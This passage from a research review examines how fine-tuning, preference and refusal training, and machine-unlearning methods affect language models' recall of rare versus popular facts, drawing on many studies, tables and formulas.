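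The pattern did not extend to WeaklyKnown facts. The small model's accuracy on these began at 15–17% and ended at about 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained it only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell to 4–5%, a relative loss of roughly 70%. The same training left HighlyKnown facts intact and lowered accuracy on MaybeKnown facts by only about four points. They suggest that this training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that suits well-stored ones and makes the others harder to retrieve.

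If that is right, alignment data that sticks to familiar material could weaken the model's recall of the facts it knows least well without teaching it anything new. The evidence is thin, though, because WeaklyKnown facts made up only 5.3% of the 3,530 development questions, or about 190. Three of the four relations also have a country or a language as the answer, so a model can often be right by guessing "United States" or "English". Some of the apparent loss may be a change in how the model guesses.

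Gekhman and colleagues also reported results by category, and theirs were mixed. The table shows accuracy at the point where training would normally stop and after 50 passes.

| What PaLM 2-S trained on | HighlyKnown facts | Share lost | MaybeKnown facts | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture of all four categories | 98.0% → 95.5% | 3% | 67.6% → 61.7% | 9% |
| WeaklyKnown facts only | 95.0% → 73.5% | 23% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 6% |
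| Unknown facts only | 95.6% → 55.8% | 42% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 31% |

Weaker facts degrade more after training on the natural mixture, in agreement with Kaplan and colleagues. But when the training set contains only poorly stored facts, the best-known facts degrade more on both measures.

This reversal comes partly from the starting point. By the time training would normally stop, the model trained only on Unknown facts scored just 52.9% on MaybeKnown questions, compared with 69.9% for a model trained on MaybeKnown examples. After 50 passes, the Unknown-only model's score was 43% below the best early-stopped score on HighlyKnown questions and 48% below it on MaybeKnown questions. This gap is small, but it is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The comparison could exaggerate the MaybeKnown loss, because a model trained on MaybeKnown examples may score higher on them than the base model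 did. Without base-model scores for each category, it remains uncertain which facts are lost first when a model is trained only on Unknown facts.

Moderately weak facts seem more fragile than well-stored ones when the training data includes a reasonable number of familiar facts, as most instruction data probably does. When new facts dominate and training continues for a long time, the damage becomes large enough to affect well-stored facts too.

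Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, suggest that forgetting also depends on whether the training data repeats a fact. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifier codes for 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes. Of the codes it already knew, the model was more likely to lose those missing from the training set. The test covered only 43 known codes, too few to compare common terms with rare ones. But the result matters for rare facts, because alignment data almost never repeats them.

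### Popular facts that broke more often

Among these experiments, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* provides the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. It uses a graph of about 430,000 Wikipedia facts and four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Each update taught a model something false, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The researchers then took the facts up to five links away in the graph that the model had answered correctly before the update, and counted how many it now got wrong. All four models got popular facts wrong more often than rare ones. The difference persisted when the updated fact was rare.

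Starting only with facts the model answered correctly is the right design, because it removes the advantage common facts get from being better known. The result is also compatible with the overlap argument.

The study's definition of popularity weakens the comparison. It counts how many facts in the graph have the same answer, so a fact about an obscure village in France counts as popular because thousands of other facts also have the answer "France". The updates were also deliberate falsehoods placed close to the facts under test. Alignment training might introduce some errors, but it does not usually concentrate them around particular facts. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that rarity alone determines which facts a model loses.

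### Forgetting in models trained from scratch

Researchers who experiment on commercial or open base models cannot easily control what happened in pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They then fine-tuned it on new people.

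The model's performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns barely changed, which counts against the generic-answer explanation in this setting. A much simpler network without attention behaved the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues conclude that most of the damage is in the feed-forward layers.

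In the larger models, by contrast, old facts survived the first pass or two, probably partly because Kaplan and colleagues mixed known facts into the training set from the start. The collapse was also incomplete, as the model still gave some correct answers about the original people even when its average loss had risen close to that of a model that had learned nothing about individuals. Some of the lost knowledge may be recoverable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models in which fine-tuning suppressed old behaviour long before the underlying representations decayed.

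All 64,000 people appeared equally often in pretraining, so the main experiment cannot compare rare and common facts. In a supplementary experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 "celebrities" and 120,000 other people, with each celebrity appearing eight times as often. The model learned the celebrities well and reached about 50% accuracy on the rest. Further training on the less frequent group raised that accuracy to nearly 70% and caused no sudden collapse.

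This suggests that training on rare facts is not harmful as long as the model has already seen the people they describe. The harm came from training on people the model had not seen. The experiment does not show which group's facts would be damaged more by such training, but fine-tuning the unbalanced model on new people would test the hypothesis directly and with little compute.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) found that models were also less likely to forget frequent tokens during pretraining. The researchers trained five models of 124 million parameters and tracked their predictions for a million tokens across 222 checkpoints. They measured forgetting by adding up every lasting rise in a token's surprisal, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability.

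The effect was modest. A token's frequency explained about 8% of the variation in forgetting, and its probability given the four preceding tokens explained another 15%. A token's predictability in its local context therefore mattered more than its overall frequency. Predictability in context is also closer to what makes a fact rare, since "Samara" is much more common than "Emma Lehmer was born in Samara". But most of the million tokens had nothing to do with facts, and the pretraining text stayed the same throughout. Alignment training changes the kind of text the model sees, so the size of the effect may differ there.

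### From fine-tuning on facts to alignment training

The evidence for cause and effect is strong for SFT, because removing the unknown facts removes the loss and slowing the model's learning of them reduces it. However, the open models in these experiments were mostly small, and the heaviest damage came from many passes over data full of unfamiliar facts. Developers can avoid both the repeated passes and the unfamiliar facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta instruction-tuned its Llama 3 models on examples chosen to match what the models had learned in pretraining.

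A drop in correct answers can also come from a change in style. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models for one pass over 9,600 questions about new facts. Scores on four tests that required written answers fell by 35 points on average, largely because the models had begun to reply in a sentence or less. On MMLU, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options instead of asking for a reply, the average change was 0.4 points. Answer length should have less effect on scores for the short factual questions in the SLiCK experiments. However, recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling it, so MMLU might miss the loss of weakly stored facts. Shi and colleagues also did not sort the MMLU questions by popularity.

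Preference training may do less of this kind of damage. In RLHF the model trains on its own answers, which should contain fewer facts that are new to it. DPO can use answers written by people or by a stronger model, which could introduce unknown facts just as SFT does. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that their findings might extend to DPO but left this for future work.

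## Experiments that delete facts on purpose

Machine unlearning trains a model to lose chosen facts, usually to remove personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge without retraining from scratch. Researchers can test the effect of frequency directly by applying the same method to a common fact and a rare one and seeing which the model loses. None of these experiments trains a model to be helpful or harmless, so they address only the effect of frequency. However, two of the methods closely resemble preference training and refusal training.

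### How deletion training works

A deletion run needs a forget set, whose answers the model should lose, and a retain set, whose answers it should keep. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big]$$

where α sets the weight on keeping the rest. The retain loss is usually ordinary supervised training. Researchers disagree about what the forget loss should achieve. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some want the model simply to stop producing the content, while others want it to reply "I don't know".

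*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) compares three forget losses. Below, x is a question such as "Where was Emma Lehmer born?" and y is its answer, "Samara".

| Method | Forget loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | Makes "Samara" less probable, without limit |
| SimNPO | $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\frac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi(y \mid x)-\gamma\big)$ | Makes "Samara" less probable, with a push that fades |
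| Refusal training | $-\log \pi(\text{I don't know} \mid x)$ | Makes "I don't know" more probable |

The SimNPO loss pushes against the answer with a strength proportional to σ((β/|y|) log π(y|x) + γ), where σ is the logistic function, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and β and γ are settings. This push shrinks as the answer becomes less probable, while the push from gradient ascent does not. With the settings for the smallest models, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, SimNPO's push falls to about half its full strength once a typical token of the answer has a probability of one in 22,000.

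SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which comes from DPO. As *CALIBURN* (2026) explains, DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and NPO uses only the rejected answer. Refusal training uses the same relabelling that Gekhman and colleagues tried on Unknown facts, but on facts the model knows.

### Ten biographies against one

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a birth city and an employer. They trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of these people and on questions about half of them. One sixth of the people, the high-count group, had ten times as many biographies as everyone else, with the same facts in different words. Another sixth was the low-count group. By the end of training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly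 and correctly answered about 80% of the questions about both groups, although training had included no questions about either group.

The researchers then deleted one attribute at a time from one group, using only questions and answers. Afterwards they tested the models by asking the question and by giving them the start of a biography sentence to complete. The completion test can reveal facts that a model still encodes but no longer recalls.

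In the 20-million-parameter model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, so frequency made little difference by that measure. But the score for completing biographies fell about 20 points further for the low-count group. The same pattern appeared with SimNPO and in the larger models, which became better at suppressing the answer to a question while still completing the biography.

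Refusal training was the exception because the completion score stayed at 98% or above for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorised "I don't know", a phrase that had never appeared in their pretraining text. In alignment terms, the models were withholding the answers.

The experiment isolates frequency well, but its rare facts were still repeated many times. The models went through the training set 100 times and could complete even the low-count biographies almost perfectly. Facts that appear only a few times in a web-trained model's training data may behave differently.

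### Facts counted in real training text

For a more realistic test, Krishnan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that text, and sorted the facts by that count into low, medium and high buckets. They deleted 100 facts from either the low or the high bucket and used the medium bucket as the retain set.

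| Type of question | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The researchers scored each bucket of facts relative to its starting point, which is close to measuring the share of known facts lost. For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot low-count facts faster than high-count ones. It could often still recognize high-count facts after it stopped giving them as answers. When the researchers showed it a question with its answer and asked whether the pair was true or false, its score on high-count facts stayed at 99% or more of the original.

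Refusal training also removed low-count facts faster here. The difference appeared in both the model's answers and its true-or-false judgements for capitals and the mixed facts, but only in the judgements for books. With the invented biographies, by contrast, refusal training left the underlying facts intact. "I don't know" must have appeared many times in OLMo's pretraining data, so the model may not have learned the phrase as an isolated response, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

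The low buckets also represent long-tail knowledge poorly. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, are in the low bucket despite 44,341 joint mentions. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* is there too, with only 128 mentions, because the search used the full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice". The test mostly compares very common facts with moderately common ones, so it provides little evidence about facts as rare as Lehmer's birthplace.

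### Pretrained facts and freshly taught ones

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, tested whether it matters for deletion if a model learned a fact in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Their benchmark, DUET (called DUAL in an earlier version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*), contains 28,600 facts with popularity scores based on Wikipedia links. They kept only facts that the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B could already recall. They then fine-tuned a second version of the model on all 28,600 facts, and deleted either the most or the least popular 5% of the facts about cities (482 facts in each case) from each version.

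Another language model judged the answers. The scores below are out of 100. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss added.

| Version of Llama | Facts deleted | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Rare | 58.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| Pretrained only | Popular | 91.5 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | Rare | 77.3 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
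| Fine-tuned on the facts | Popular | 86.2 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 27.6 |

The pretrained model lost 37–40% of its score on rare facts and 11–13% on popular ones. The fine-tuned model showed the opposite pattern, losing about 70% on popular facts and 26–34% on rare ones. A smaller test across several subjects showed the same reversal.

Borisiuk and colleagues report that the pretrained model improved on popular facts during deletion, based on its answers sharing more words with the reference answers. The judged scores in the table fell, however, so the model's phrasing may have changed more than its knowledge. The token probabilities are stronger evidence of fragility. Under gradient ascent, the correct token for a rare fact dropped on average from about 9th to 230th in the pretrained model's ranking of possible next tokens, while for a popular fact it dropped from 34th to 42nd.

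Gemma-7B gave nearly opposite results. Measured by word overlap, its pretrained version lost more popular facts than rare ones with all three methods. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had chosen the facts by testing Llama. Gemma's judged score on the rare facts was only 21 out of 100 before any deletion, so it had little rare knowledge to lose.

*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper in the student workshop of the same conference, used 11,600 questions from PopQA, sorted by page views. The original eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.6 out of 100 on the most popular 15% of facts and only 5.1 on the least popular, so the researchers fine-tuned every model on all the facts before deleting any. The fine-tuning also mattered because, according to *Confess What You Know* (2026), asking a model to forget facts it never memorised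 erases nothing and badly damages its general ability.

The next table shows word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after deleting 10% of the facts. The RMU method scrambles the model's internal representation of the facts to be deleted.

| Model | Facts deleted | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rare | 96.9 | 63.3 | 85.2 | 76.3 | 72.6 |
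| Llama-3.1-8B | Popular | 100.0 | 19.1 | 99.8 | 41.1 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Rare | 46 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Gemma 7B | Popular | 91 | 85 | 89 | 87 | 74 |

Gemma lost a larger share of its rare facts than of its popular ones with every method. Llama did too under gradient difference and RMU, but it lost a far larger share of its popular facts under gradient ascent and NPO. The paper concludes that popular facts are harder to remove, but its Llama results better support the finding that removing them does more damage elsewhere. Deleting popular facts by gradient ascent cut Llama's score on the retain set from 98.9 to 40.9, while deleting rare ones left it at 86.7.

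Whether rare or popular facts suffer more also depends on how strong the training is. When the researchers deleted only 5% of the facts, Llama's scores fell by 5 to 19 points on rare facts and by at most 4 on popular ones across all four methods. These were the gentlest runs, and because alignment training is also meant to be gentle, they are the paper's strongest support for the hypothesis. But a low learning rate did not always protect popular facts. When gradient ascent was used to delete 15% of the facts at a third of the usual learning rate, the score on popular facts halved, while the score on rare facts fell by about 3 points.

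### Why popularity does not settle the order

Fine-tuning gives every fact the same amount of recent training, which should narrow the gap in margins between common and rare facts. It may also store them in a form that is easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that two models trained on images and text lost fine-tuned knowledge within the first pass of NPO, while pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly. These effects would explain why popular facts stop being harder to remove than rare ones, but not why they become easier to remove.

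A fact's connections to other facts may affect whether it survives deletion. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the names in them were linked to central figures. Before deletion, models answered the well-connected questions more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlation stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after a method that trains the model to give generic replies. It turned negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a drift penalty, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. Shah and colleagues think this is because connected facts share weights, which gradient ascent disturbs repeatedly. The deletion method may therefore matter as much as the fact's popularity.

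In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that facts learned in several wordings were easier to delete than those learned in one. Popular facts appear on the web more often and in more wordings. The extra mentions may make them harder to delete, while the extra wordings may make them easier to delete.

Some rare material even resists deletion. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) edited emails by changing only the area codes of phone numbers, to the rarest code in the dataset. After deletion, these emails and similar examples from other datasets usually leaked at least 20% more. But the test measures whether an attacker can tell that a model trained on a particular text, which can be possible even when the model can't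 answer a question about the content.

### What would have to hold for alignment training

Deletion experiments show which facts a model loses when it is trained to forget them. Preference and safety training doesn't target facts such as Lehmer's birthplace for removal, so these results apply to it only if its side effects act on rare facts in a similar way.

Deletion has side effects. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated harmless questions that the pretrained model could answer, and after deletion the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of them (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*). *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that the damage is worst for retained facts whose internal representations lie closest to those of the deleted facts. Neither result separates common knowledge from rare knowledge. Krishnan and colleagues also tested models on a group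 of people whose facts they had not tried to delete. Scores for that group fell by 25% on questions and 10% on completions, but everyone in it had appeared equally often. Comparing people who appear often with people who appear rarely within such a group would come much closer to the situation in alignment training.

The side effects would also have to lower the probability of true answers. In preference training, the rejected answer to a factual question will often be false, so lowering the probability of "Moscow" helps the correct answer, "Samara". The risk is greater when training lowers the probability of both answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes how DPO can do this, shifting probability to other replies. DPO then acts more like NPO than its purpose suggests. RLHF's drift penalty should limit this shift.

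Refusal training would have the same effect as in OLMo only if its examples taught the model to decline questions about little-known subjects and the habit spread to subjects it does know. Even then, a model that failed to answer might still know the fact. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, used three methods to delete knowledge of popular and niche entities, then asked multiple-choice questions that described the entity without naming it. Models that no longer answered direct questions about niche entities still got 60–90% of the multiple-choice questions right.

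## Base models compared with their aligned versions

Researchers test how alignment affects stored facts by asking a base model and its released aligned version the same questions. These comparisons combine famous and obscure facts into one score, so they can show that a model lost facts but not whether it lost the rare ones first.

### Counting the answers that flip

A model that scores 800 out of 1,000 both before and after alignment may have kept all 800 facts, or lost 150 and gained 150 others. To tell these cases apart, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They counted the questions that flipped from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer.

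Most of the tests were multiple choice, so luck causes some of the flips. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show 25% forgetting, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. With four options, every lucky guess comes with three unlucky ones on average, so a model's wrong answers reveal roughly how many of its right answers were luck. They multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the error rate after it, and subtract the result from the raw count of flips, F:

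$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

Here a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training, and any negative result counts as zero.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no answer flips from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Since 20% of the original answers were wrong, an estimated 6.7% of all answers were lucky guesses. Of those, 30% would flip to wrong, which accounts for 2 of the 10 points. The formula gives a corrected figure of 8 points, although the paper's text gives about 6 for the same example.

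The correction is probably too small. It applies the aligned model's overall error rate of 30% to the questions that the base model answered correctly by luck. But if the base model had to guess, the aligned model probably has to guess too, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. In that case luck accounts for 5 of the 10 points. The problem matters most for obscure facts, because both models guess on those questions. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each model several times and counted only the questions on which two runs agreed, which removes many lucky guesses. The two measures were highly correlated across the sub-benchmarks.

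They also report a ceiling for each test, the share of questions whose answers the base model had truly learned. In the example, the ceiling is 73%, so the model lost 8 of 73 points, or 11% of what it had learned.

### What instruction tuning changed

The table shows the corrected results for the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, in percentage points. Each cell gives the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong, then the share that changed from wrong to right.

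| Category | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Maths | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
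| All categories | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

Losses are largest in the Culture and Knowledge categories, but they are weak evidence that alignment damages stored facts. Culture consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in the other it recommends a film. Knowledge combines counting objects in a list, answering questions about a short story supplied in the prompt, and two MMLU subjects, "global facts" and "miscellaneous". Only the two MMLU subjects rely mainly on stored facts, and neither tests obscure ones.

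Liberal arts is a better guide. It covers 19 MMLU subjects, including prehistory, world religions and European history. The models lost 5 to 9 points in this category and gained nearly as much, or slightly more in two cases. But this is still exam material, which textbooks and revision websites repeat many times.

Larger models lost less overall. From smallest to largest, the four Qwen models lost 17%, 14%, 11% and 9% of what their base versions knew. Losses also fell with size in the Qwen Coder series, from 13.0 points at 3 billion parameters to 8.4 at 32 billion. The trend did not hold for Culture and Knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost more than three times as many points on Knowledge as the smallest one, although it also had more to lose.

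The gains in maths are partly due to how the researchers prompted the models. They gave base models a few worked examples to teach the format, and told aligned models to think step by step. Seven of the nine maths tests come from MMLU, where the base models' examples contained no reasoning, so the base models had to answer straight away while the aligned models could work through the problem. The prompts differed in the same way for every liberal arts subject, where reasoning might have helped an aligned model recover a fact that it could no longer give directly.

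A model can also lose facts without multiple-choice tests detecting the loss. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning on a single subject area, a model's score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself, dropped from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on MMLU and a medical multiple-choice exam held steady or rose slightly. Such narrow training is harsher than ordinary instruction tuning, and TriviaQA was scored by exact match, which can mark correct answers wrong when their phrasing changes. Even so, the gap suggests that stable MMLU scores are not proof that recall has survived.

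Harmon and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. QwQ-32B, trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, lost 5.4 points overall but gained 54.8 on maths problems that require a written answer. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 9.3 points overall and 29.0 on Culture. Models trained only on maths or code generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture of subjects.

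Some of the largest losses came from failures to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4 points, mainly because it did not follow the required format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the answer options were numbers, some code-trained models answered with the number instead of the letter. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced such outliers without changing the overall trends.

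### An older test built from bare examples

Before these question-by-question counts, the broadest comparison was *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 35 pretrained and 14 fine-tuned models. These were mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and the first Gemma, so the figures are out of date. The question set is still unusually wide, with 20,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured data, across 50 relations such as birth dates, composers and record labels.

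To test whether a model knew Einstein's birth year, the researchers gave it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", with 50 examples in the real tests, and left it to infer the pattern instead of asking it a question. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to 100 possible answers, one of which was correct. A random guess would be right 1% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option test, so a model was much less likely to succeed by luck.

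Accuracy dropped in 12 of the 13 base and fine-tuned pairs that they report in detail. The table shows a selection.

| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Share of the base model's facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Chat | 74.1% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | Chat | 84.6% | 73.9% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 79.3% | 63.9% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2, SFT | 83.2% | 83.5% | 93% |
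| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2, DPO | 83.2% | 81.7% | 91% |
| Gemma 2B | Instruction-tuned | 66.6% | 48.8% | 58% |
| Gemma 7B | Instruction-tuned | 74.9% | 51.1% | 56% |

The overlap in the last column suggests more turnover than the accuracies do. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell only 3 points overall, but if it kept 81% of its facts, it must have lost about 14 points' worth and gained about 11. This estimate is rough because the overlap is an average over relations. Some of the turnover is probably educated guessing, since a model that doesn't know who composed a piece may still favor the more famous names on the list.

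The test format favours base models, which have done little except continue text, while fine-tuned models have learned to expect a conversation. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, point out that instruction tuning can make a model forget or become too conversational or verbose, and that either effect can weaken its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. An aligned model that handles bare lists badly would score lower on every relation without losing any facts. It is hard to say how much of Gemma's 24-point drop comes from this.

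### The instruction tax

A more recent study, *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tried to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry to a competition in which open models of up to 32 billion parameters had to list facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where a person died. The rules banned lookups and further training.

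To choose a model, they ran a quick test on 100 questions about the areas of places, counting an answer as correct if it fell within 5% of the true figure. They asked each question in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers for each. The voted score is the share of questions on which the most common answer was right. The sampling ceiling is the share on which at least one answer was right, which is the highest score any method of choosing among the sampled answers could reach.

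They tested the aligned models both through the normal chat interface and with the same unfinished sentences they gave the base models, such as "The total area of Vygozero is".

| Model | Base, completion | Aligned, chat | Aligned, completion | Ceiling, base → aligned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
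| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

Aligned Gemma 3 27B did equally badly in both formats, so the chat interface can't explain the gap of about 0.3. Gemma 2 27B, a model of the same size from the previous generation, lost only 0.08, or eight questions out of 100, which could be noise. Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they scored it on, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

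The fall in the ceiling is the strongest sign that alignment does more than make a model choose worse answers. In the two Gemma 3 models, many correct areas never appeared in any sample after alignment. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned, but the test can't establish that. If an aligned model still gives the right area 5% of the time, 12 samples will miss it 54% of the time. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which could lower the ceiling in the same way. More varied answers also give a base model more chances to land within 5% of the truth by luck. The lower ceiling shows that the right answer became much less likely, but not whether the model still encodes it.

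The gap shrank in the complete competition system, which covers all six kinds of fact and draws 64 to 256 answers per question. In this comparison, only the model weights and some refitted thresholds changed.

| Model | Loss on the area test | Loss in the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.35 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.08 | 0.000 |

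In absolute terms, Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.602 to 0.517 and Mistral Nemo from 0.588 to 0.572. Losses ranged from zero to 0.085, which suggests that they depend on how particular developers train their models and that alignment need not damage recall. But four pairs, three of them from one company, are too few to show which training choices matter.

Khalil and Mourad break down results by type of fact only for Gemma 3 27B. They compare the base model in their final system with the aligned model in a separate chat system, which they built to give the aligned model a fair chance. The chat system proposed answers, checked each with yes-or-no questions and then chose the best set.

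| Type of fact | Base | Aligned | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that border a country | 0.958 | 0.946 | 1% |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.872 | 0.784 | 10% |
| City where a person died | 0.570 | 0.480 | 16% |
| Winners of an award | 0.338 | 0.271 | 20% |
| Area of a place | 0.820 | 0.617 | 25% |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 0.316 | 0.160 | 49% |

This order is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Atlases and encyclopaedias often repeat national borders, while few pages give the capacity of a minor stadium, and the aligned model lost half its score on capacities and almost nothing on borders. However, the two worst results were for the two types of fact with a number as the answer, so alignment may have damaged recall of exact figures in particular. Nearly a fifth of the questions had no answer, such as the place of death of someone still alive, and a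 model earned full marks for leaving these blank. A model that had become worse at judging when to answer would therefore score lower even if it had lost no facts. Sorting the lakes and stadiums by popularity within each type would remove most of these doubts.

### Tests on which aligned models do better

In other comparisons, alignment improves factual answers. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answer is a list. It gave the base models worked examples to show them the expected format, but instruction tuning still raised the score substantially in all three pairs of models. Part of the gain may reflect presentation, because a language model graded the answers and the base models were more likely to mix list styles.

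*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on population statistics. Aligned models matched or beat their base versions in every family, although the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on some tasks. On several tasks, only the base model scored zero. It probably failed to use the expected format, because even a model with little knowledge of the statistics should get something right.

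These results don't cancel the losses on bare lists and unfinished sentences, because the tests measure different skills. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models with a chat template instead of worked examples, the models appeared to have forgotten far more than they had, because they put their answers inside code. The fairest approach is to test each model in several formats and compare the best results, as Khalil and Mourad did on their area questions. They still found a large loss in Gemma 3.

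### Where the facts are stored

A drop in recall might also leave traces inside the model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for them by comparing base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used a technique called causal tracing, which works by transplanting part of one calculation into another:

1. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and token.
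2. They gave it a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. They ran the false statement again, replaced a single internal state with the one from the true statement, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

Repeating this for every position maps where the model holds the relevant information. For Llama, the maps of the base and aligned versions were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Transplanting internal states from the base model into the aligned one also worked almost every time, but transplants in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that alignment keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

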